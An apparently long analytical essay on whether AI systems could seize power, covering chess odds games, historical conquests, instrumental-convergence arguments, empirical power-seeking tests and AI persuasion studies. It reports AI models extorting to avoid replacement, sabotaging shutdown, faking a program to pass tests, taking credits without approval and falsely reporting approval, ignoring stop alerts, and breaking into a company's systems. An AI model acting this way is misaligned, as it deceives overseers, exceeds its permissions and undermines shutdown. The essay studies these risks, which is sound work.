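Chess players have long evened up games between unequal players by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, a practice called giving odds. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so each side starts with 39 points.

titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100, tried this against Stockfish. In an equal game, the rating gap implied a chance of about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook, it won almost always. titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

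Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, so point values do not explain such different results. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game. Until then, the amateur is in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, because resources help only if their owner can use them in time.

The amateur's best strategy was to exchange pieces whenever possible. Because titotal started with an extra queen, the material count was 39 points to 30. After both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, it was 27 to 18, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with.

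titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity facing a superior AI system to an amateur facing a grandmaster. In titotal's view, some imbalance of resources will always be too large for any intelligence to overcome. People might also defeat a rogue system with the help of a less intelligent system that they could control.

Other chess programs have since made the first part of this argument look weaker. Programs that model their opponent as a strong but fallible human do far better than Stockfish, which chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. When Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it has little basis for choosing the one most likely to confuse a human. A comment on the LessWrong version of the experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, suggests that this explains titotal's results.

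The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero has versions built for odds games. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, ordinary Leela played grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights in March 2024 and lost 3–7. After the developers adapted it for odds games, it beat grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses at knight odds in an unofficial match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

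These versions avoid exchanges, the reverse of titotal's strategy. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the programs on his home computers and helps to develop them, so he is not a neutral observer, but the games are public.

Leela still lost a slow match in January 2025. Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster, had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, and Leela moved almost at once. In Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a forum discussion, Kaufman reports that Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. VnExpress says that he won the first two by blocking the centre with pawns, a kind of position that chess programs have long handled badly. Fast games have gone very differently:

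| Piece Leela gave up | Speed | Opponent | Leela's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Slow | Joel Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 | VnExpress |
| Knight | Fast | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 8.5–0.5 | Blass |
| Knight | Fast | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Fast | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |

Nakamura did better than most at knight odds. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 fast games against the same version, with no wins, according to a post by Kaufman that the forum user Father (2025) quotes.

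Good chess players now find it hard to beat the program Leela even in slow games that they start a rook ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 such games against players ranging from strong amateurs to international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The organisers offered prize money and guarded against cheating, so this was a stricter test than most online play. Players won only when they played almost perfectly, scoring at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy.

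At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games but only 2,321 in slow ones. Kaufman estimates that a slow match against Leela would be fair at rook odds for a player rated about 2,400, and at knight odds for one rated about 2,600.

In the latest and even harder test, in March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, succeeded. He won 20 to 14 after losing on his first day.

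These results show that people are bad at guessing when a handicap is too large, though they do not refute titotal's claim that such a handicap always exists. In the Jerusalem report, Kaufman writes that a human now needs to be close to an international master just to break even in fast games when Leela starts without a queen. An estimate based on Stockfish would have been wrong by more than a thousand rating points, although the faster pace probably accounts for some of the difference. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* warns that online results may also overstate the program's strength.

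A handicap is also worth less to a weak player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Humanity's lead in money and weapons would likewise help only to the extent that people knew how to use it against an unfamiliar opponent.

Chess leaves out much that would matter in a real conflict. Players see the whole board and cannot change sides, invent new pieces or hide that a game has begun. titotal thinks secrecy, betrayal and new technology would all favour the more intelligent side. But a chess program's opponent cannot cut off its electricity, and Leela's opponents were not allowed to use a chess program of their own. With Stockfish's help, Benjamin would have had little trouble winning with an extra knight.

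### Small armies that conquered large states

In war, unlike chess, people can change sides. In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force with a tiny share of the world's resources can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if its technology and cunning are better, but not vastly better, than its opponents'.

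Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 and gained control of much of the region's trade.

Historians attribute much of the Spaniards' success to other causes. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasises disease, divisions among the local peoples and steel weapons. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out of the city. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to a civil war that Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala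 and other rivals of the Aztecs fought alongside fewer than a thousand Spaniards in the final siege of Tenochtitlan.

After readers raised objections about disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Albuquerque is his best case against the disease objection, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But Albuquerque captured ports, which ships with cannon could attack and supply, and did not conquer the large inland states. He also failed to take Calicut and Aden.

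The objection that Cortés relied on local allies is more ambiguous. He succeeded partly by persuading them to fight, and an AI system might also find human allies. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs and used Cortés as much as he used them. A small force in a united country would have found far fewer allies.

The three cases are also unusual successes. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. An estimate of how often small forces win would have to include failed expeditions like his.

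There is no reason to think that the Spanish conquerors were more intelligent than the people they defeated. They had better weapons and long experience of conquest elsewhere, while the Aztecs and Incas knew almost nothing about Europe. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small group with a few important advantages can win with far fewer resources. They are only indirect evidence about intelligence, because it would have to supply such advantages by itself.

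### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

A more capable mind gains little at a task that people already do almost as well as possible. Grace calls the room for improvement "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, since any careful adult can force a draw against the best possible player. Forks have little, because even a brilliant designer could hardly improve on a handle with prongs. Humans have a lot of headroom in chess, since they lose to a program that starts without a rook. But chess has a ceiling too. The best programs usually draw with one another, and many experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw.

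For other tasks, the limit is information. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that they double every two days:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/2)

To forecast ten days further ahead with the same accuracy, meteorologists would then need measurements 32 times as precise, and for 30 days, about 33,000 times as precise. Better reasoning can make the most of the data, but it can't replace missing measurements. If human behaviour is similarly chaotic, complicated schemes to manipulate people will soon go wrong.

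But this limit applies to everyone, and an agent in a conflict only has to predict better than its opponents. Grace accepts that competitive tasks probably have plenty of room for better performance for this reason. An agent can also sometimes control what it cannot predict. For example, a general who doesn't know which road the enemy will take can blow up the bridge that all the roads lead to.

Experiments take time as well. If developing a drug takes four years of thinking and six years of trials, a system that thinks a thousand times as fast would still need just over six years, making the project only about 1.7 times as fast. A better scientist might need fewer trials or run several at once, but patients would not respond to treatment any sooner. In Grace's sketch of a world with little headroom, science becomes extremely fast only where thinking was the main obstacle, which excludes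 medicine. Her own guess, which she calls uncertain, is that there is a lot of headroom.

Grace also argues that people often credit one mind with the achievements of a society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, worked on it. We should therefore not expect an AI system somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann to produce better weapons alone.

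Grace anticipates two replies to this. The first is that for some problems, the best individual matters more than the number of people. If no human can prove a certain theorem, the first system that can prove it surpasses all of humanity on that problem, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. The second is that there may be more than one system. She thinks a group of systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Much therefore depends on how many copies would be running and how many of them would be working towards the same goal.

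Companies are agents that can do far more than any one person, and they pursue goals that differ from the public's. Grace points out that if "corporation" replaces "AI system" in the argument for AI takeover, the argument seems to predict that corporations will destroy the world. Companies do cause harm, but governments mostly keep them under control. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because companies consist of people, who can refuse an order or report a crime, and a company of AI systems might have no employees who would do either.

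### From games to open-ended work

We could learn more about power from results in games if skill carried over from one task to another. The chess programs provide mixed evidence that it does. Ordinary Leela was far stronger than any human in equal games, but it lost to Navara at knight odds until its developers adapted it. Its strength in equal games did not automatically make it good at playing from behind, even though the rules were the same. Yet the version that gave up its queen for a knight used a network trained for rook odds and still beat nearly everyone.

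Developers can also improve such a system without further training. In the Jerusalem report, Kaufman says that changes to how the program searches for moves had brought a great deal of recent progress at rook odds, while better networks had brought none. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes one such search method. These changes made Leela much better at overcoming a lack of resources, but only in chess.

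Running a shop is closer to ordinary life than playing a game is, because nobody lists the legal moves. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude manage a small shop in its office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but it sold some goods for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. Its skill at programming and answering questions was not enough to make it a competent shopkeeper. Later that year, newer models with better software mostly made a profit. Staff could still persuade the newer version to consider foolish deals, which would be a serious weakness in a system trying to outwit people who wanted to stop it.

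## Whether more capable AI systems would seek power

An AI system that could outwit people would still need a reason to seek power over them. LeCun thinks it would have none, because the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and engineers don't have to build it into AI. The main reply is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as power, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Money is a familiar example, since even people who don't care about it for its own sake want some.

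### Power as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless their designers counteract them. Bostrom gave the best-known version of this idea in 2012. He argued that certain intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines Bostrom's version.

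In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) lists the main examples from Bostrom and Omohundro:

- **Survival:** An agent that no longer exists cannot work towards its goal. In the AI researcher Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.
- **Keeping the same goals:** If people give the agent a new goal, it will stop pursuing the old one.
- **Better thinking:** An agent that reasons better will usually achieve more.
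- **Better technology:** Stronger tools help with most tasks.
- **Resources:** So do money, materials and computing power.

Simple AI systems have learned to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to build barricades by locking blocks in place, and then to take the ramps before the seekers could use them to climb over. Carlsmith notes that the researchers were not trying to discourage this, and that it is unclear how much the agents planned. The experiment shows that training can produce resource-seeking in agents with no evolutionary history, but it does not show that this will happen when developers are trying to prevent it.

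### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith builds instrumental convergence into a longer argument about existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls a system misaligned if faults in its goals make it act in ways its designers did not intend. His six claims are that by 2070:

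1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
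6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 he put the probability of all six at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He presents these as rough personal estimates.

A system can be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. This could do serious harm, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's future. The danger would be much greater if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped engineers from disconnecting it. He accepts that a grid system might never consider such plans, which makes instrumental convergence an empirical claim that could be false. But the system would have to keep overlooking plans it could tell would work, and he doubts that developers could easily arrange this.

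One objection is that many people plan cleverly without seeking much power. Carlsmith answers that this may reflect their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because it will probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The loyal advisers in LeCun's comparison may be content partly because they have no easy and safe way to replace their leaders. If so, a more capable system would have more reason to seek power, because it could gain more kinds of power easily enough to justify the effort.

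Carlsmith also replies that some versions of LeCun and Zador's evolutionary objection miss the point, because the argument starts from the usefulness of power, not from human ambition.

He takes a stronger version more seriously. Evolution had no goal of producing animals that avoid power, whereas developers can reward a system for not seeking it. If this training works reliably, the usefulness of power will have little effect on whether systems seek it.

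### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) stated the thesis mathematically. In a small example that shows the main idea, an agent can go left to a single end state, or right to a junction where it can choose any of three other end states. It stays permanently in the end state it reaches, and only the value of that state counts.

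Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw the values of the four end states independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. With 99 states on the right and one on the left, the probability would be 99%.

If the single state on the left represents being switched off, most goals lead the agent to avoid it, because avoiding it keeps more states available. This happens even if nobody gave the agent a wish to survive.

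"Power" in the theorem means how well an agent can expect to do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. Formally, the power of a position s is

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If the values in the example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, and the single state has a power of 1/2.

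The full theorem does not require independent draws. Any four different values can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the highest value lies on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements of this kind when they say that "most" goals favour keeping options open.

Power in this sense is much broader than power over people and would include Jesty's use of cowpox. An agent that wanted only to save whales would also have more power if it had more options.

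The theorem covers agents that always make the best possible choice, which no real system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to any decision-maker that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its goal. This addresses the objection that real systems are imperfect, but it does not show which goals training will give them.

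### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
3. They will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money and influence, few would commit a serious crime for them, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The usefulness of power directly supports only the first claim, but the last two steps of Carlsmith's argument depend on the third.

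Defenders usually argue for the third claim by saying that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals are not enough. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, a system would have to care far too little about humans losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

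Training sometimes gives systems badly wrong goals. Developers rewarded one system for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked dry, and it put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see any. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that such systems are very simple, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

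This is weak evidence about what a system would do. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand human wishes in any case, because understanding them is useful. The difficulty is getting a system to act on them. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) reports a clear example of the difference. Asked to build the database program SQLite, GPT-5 mini failed, then read the file that would test its work and made a fake program that gave the answers the test expected. A model able to do this could surely have explained that a fake program was not what the user wanted. Still, Thorstad is right that no known training failure, including this one, comes close to disempowering humanity.

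Thorstad also raises three objections to the theorem. The first is that it concerns shutdown, and a system can avoid shutdown without trying to control anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such systems would gather resources at others' expense. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce a system's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

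The second objection is that adding states can change the result of a theorem based on counting them. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing except, say, count sheep. In the small example, replacing the single state on the left with nine sheep-counting states would make the agent go left in nine cases out of 12. If this worked, developers could make systems safe by offering them Dreamland. If it would not work, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states.

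The third objection is the strongest. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he places on these outcomes would turn him into a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements of his values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, the probability of 3/4 in the small example is right only for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals. Developers know a good deal more than that, because they choose what to train a system on and what to reward.

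Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that a defender of the argument for catastrophic risk could reply that it holds even if developers know something about a system's goals, as long as they cannot be extremely confident before releasing it that they have trained the default tendency away. Even a small chance of failure would be serious if the result could be permanent. This is a good reply, but it makes the theorem less important. The size of the risk then depends mainly on how reliable training is, and we cannot learn that from mathematics about randomly chosen goals.

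### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney is undecided about the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because he does not know whether reliable training will be difficult. But he thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals contains "at least an element of truth". He studies an agent that chooses whatever gives it the best expected result and whose final goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He finds that several kinds of power are useful for most goals such an agent could have.

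But he also finds that this often does not help predict what an agent will do, because many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose the agent in the small example had three end states on the left and three different ones on the right. Neither direction would give it more power, so it would be equally likely to choose either. Many real choices may be like this. A large laboratory would give a system more power to cure diseases, and a television network would give it more power to win votes, so its choice between them would depend on its goals.

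The instrumental convergence thesis is most informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option let the agent bring about any outcome at all, no other option could serve its goals better, whatever those goals were. The thesis is less informative about the steps an agent might take to gain that power.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested whether existing language models seek power, but many of the most striking results are hard to interpret. In one 2025 experiment, models played an assistant at a fictional company that planned to replace them, and some resorted to extortion. They may have been playing the part the scene suggested, since the human writing they were trained on includes many stories about rebellious machines. In another 2025 experiment, models working on simple maths tasks often sabotaged a mechanism for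 shutting them down, but other researchers later traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. Tests can also underestimate power-seeking, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to reduce these problems by giving ten models seven ordinary, low-stakes office and computing tasks. In one, a model had to keep an online service from slowing down as its budget ran out. The official method was to scale the service back and ask for more money, but the model could also take credits from another team without the required approval. Other tasks offered a chance to disable a shutdown control or use someone else's account. Software checked what each model did, so the results did not depend on the reasons it gave.

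The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Each task came in eight versions, with 210 runs per version. The table shows the number of shortcuts in seven of the versions, calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version of the task | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Standard version, shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, and success described as critical | 4 |
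| Forbidden, critical, and described in existential terms | 3 |
| Rules left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, but official method blocked | 37 |

Models took the shortcut much more often when it was more useful, but telling them that success was critical made no difference. They almost never took a shortcut that would not help, even when the rules allowed it. Instrumental convergence would predict this pattern, which counts against the idea that models have a general urge to take whatever they can. But the models were using small amounts of power to finish a task they had been given. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent plans against users' interests.

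Models sometimes misreported what they had done. After taking credits without approval, Gemini 3 Flash reported that the finance department had approved the transfer. Only 11 runs contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, and it took no shortcut in ten of them. The real number may be higher, because a model could suspect a test without mentioning it.

Azarm and colleagues ran a longer test in which seven models worked as administrators of a Linux system. Each model did a series of ten tasks 40 times, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another model looked for actions that went beyond what a task required, such as gaining extra access or concealing earlier actions, and people then checked the cases it flagged. They confirmed 40 cases, or 1.4% of the tasks. To check that the method worked, the researchers told one model to acquire privileges and resist termination, and this was detected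 every time.

In half of the runs, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The warning did not clearly increase power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to it by openly repairing earlier work when its score fell too low.

The total is low partly because Azarm and colleagues recorded resistance to a change of goal separately. They sent models a security alert that told them to abandon their work and included a code introduced in earlier instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40%. The reason both models gave was that the alert could be a trick, which a careful human administrator might also say. But a system's good reason for ignoring an alert would not help people who urgently needed to stop it.

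Power is useful only to a system that has goals, and it is unclear how far language models have goals beyond their current task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a 2026 paper, reports a consistent gap between the preferences and the behaviour of a range of recent language models. The paper did not cover the newest models, and training a model to carry out longer projects might narrow the gap.

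Serious intrusions have also happened outside such tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. On that reading, they took access that nobody had given them in pursuit of a narrow goal, without any ambition to rule anyone.

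### Training and capability

If capability alone produced a motive to seek power, the most capable models should seek it most. Azarm and colleagues also recorded how many tasks the models completed in their test, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows five of the models. The number of power-seeking cases is each model's corrected rate multiplied by its 400 tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, depending on conditions | Tasks with power-seeking, out of 400 |
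|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 1 |

The models that completed more tasks had slightly more cases, but a difference of a few cases could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 22, more than the other six models together. Some of these probably came from confusion, because it saw the names of later tasks in a queue and began them without instructions.

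Persistence may explain part of the pattern. Models sought power about nine times as often on tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns as on tasks they finished in five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, so it rarely reached the point where other models began to cheat. A more capable system that keeps working on harder problems will more often be in situations where extra access would help.

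The results of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point more strongly to training. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, among the most capable models they tested, took no shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash took them in 17.3% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model from the same developer, did so in 16.7%. The two Gemini models therefore behaved almost identically despite their difference in size, while equally advanced models from other developers behaved very differently. When the official method was blocked in the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that money was still short and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, reminding them of the rules reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to four.

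In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 written scenarios at successive stages of its training. The scenarios involved behaviors such as evading shutdown, self-replication or deceiving people. A second model judged whether the answers contained power-seeking or similar reasoning.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
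|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25% |
| After learning from comparisons of better and worse answers | 38% |
| After 200 steps of practice on problems with checkable answers | 46% |
| Final version | 12% |

The last stage of training rewards correct solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, so the model was presumably getting better at reasoning while its rate of power-seeking answers fell. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 36% after the first stage to 22% at the end. Power-seeking answers therefore do not always become more common as training makes a model more capable.

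The exact percentages are less reliable. Two judges agreed on only 69% of the answers on average, and on 55% near the peak. The test also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If later versions used more of that space for preliminary reasoning, some answers may have ended before they reached a plan. And since the test used written scenarios, it measured what the model wrote, not what the model would do with real access.

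For current models, then, the way a developer trains a system seems to affect its motives more than how capable it is. This may not stay true of systems that could realistically take control. Suppose that a system values complete control at 1, continuing to serve people at v, and a failed attempt, after which people switch it off, at 0. If p is its chance of success, it expects to do better by trying to take control when

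p > v

Training mainly determines v, the value a system places on serving people relative to ruling them, and capability mainly raises p, its chance of succeeding if it tries to take control. A system with v = 0.9 would try only if its chance of success were above 90%. A system that cared enough about people keeping control would prefer serving them to ruling them, so its v would be above 1 and it would not try even if success were certain. A system with v = 0.3 would behave as loyally as either of them while its chance of success was below 30%. Tests on systems too weak to take control therefore cannot distinguish the three by whether they try.

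## Whether AI systems could win trust, authority and allies

An AI system's chance of taking control would depend heavily on how many people helped it or did not resist. This is the strongest point made by critics such as Patel, who think power comes mainly from authority and trust. To win enough support, an AI system would have to persuade people, bargain with them, or find allies among other AI systems.

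### Persuading people

*Artificial Influence* (2023) listed reasons why AI might one day be more persuasive than people. A system can draft many replies and send the best one, it never tires, and it has no reputation to protect. But early systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people.

That has changed, at least for typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer assigned each person to a human or an AI persuader without telling them which. The table shows how far human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something else, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

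| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Four of the debaters were world champions. The group chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours each on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by about four.

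The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. It normally sent 294 words within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims very closely predicted how far opinions moved.

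The AI's lead therefore seems to come from delivering more information, not from better reasoning or insight into people. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews, similarly found that factual content mattered more than a model's size or tailoring a message to its reader. Matching some of the world's best debaters at their own pace still takes considerable skill, but these results don't suggest that a much more intelligent system would be proportionally more persuasive.

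In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for it increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving up part of a pound is a very mild example of that, so the result counts against their prediction but does not disprove it.

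Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, so typed chat is also an unfamiliar medium for them. The experiments paired strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might not beat someone the audience already knows and trusts. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A ruler needs supporters who stay loyal for years, often at some personal sacrifice.

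Frequent contact might make up for some of this fading. One reader of Patel's essay imagines an election in which only one candidate can speak to every voter individually. A human campaign would need about 2.3 million hours to spend 14 minutes with each of ten million voters, which is a year's work for more than 1,500 canvassers. Copies of an AI system could hold all the conversations in a day. But voters would have to agree to talk, whereas the participants in the experiments were paid to do so.

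### Fluent text as a status cue

People who sound confident often gain influence they don't deserve. A chatbot has no height or posture, but it can sound confident, and it can claim to be a doctor. *Artificial Influence* warns that people may credit a system with the qualities of whatever role it plays.

Confident wording does not explain the AI's success in these experiments. An earlier comparison with paid human persuaders had suggested that emphatic words gave a model part of its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and fewer hedges such as "perhaps". Adjusting for both left the AI's lead intact.

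People may treat the length of an answer as a sign of knowledge. A person who can immediately produce 300 relevant words full of figures usually knows the subject, so it is sensible to trust fluency in people. But a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

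Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar weakness in their audience, who were hardly any more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false. Inaccurate claims changed people's opinions roughly as much as accurate ones. The researchers could not tell whether people took a larger number of arguments as a sign of a strong case or were simply more likely to hear one that convinced them.

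An AI system could therefore gain undeserved prestige, as a confident person can. It could also adapt its explanations to each listener, which would weaken Simonton's reason for thinking that followers reject leaders much more intelligent than they are. People might learn to distrust fluent text, but research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

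Prestige alone would not give an AI system authority, however. A chatbot that convinced a general would still need the general to give the orders. To use the powers of an office, a system would have to keep persuading the person who holds it, as influential advisers have always done, or persuade people to give it those powers. People already delegate powers to AI agents on a small scale when they let them spend their money.

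### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

When agents bargain for people, researchers can measure how much a more capable model gains. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), versions of Claude traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents could complete deals without asking anyone. In two of the four runs, a random half of the employees had a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of the company's best model at the time, Opus 4.5.

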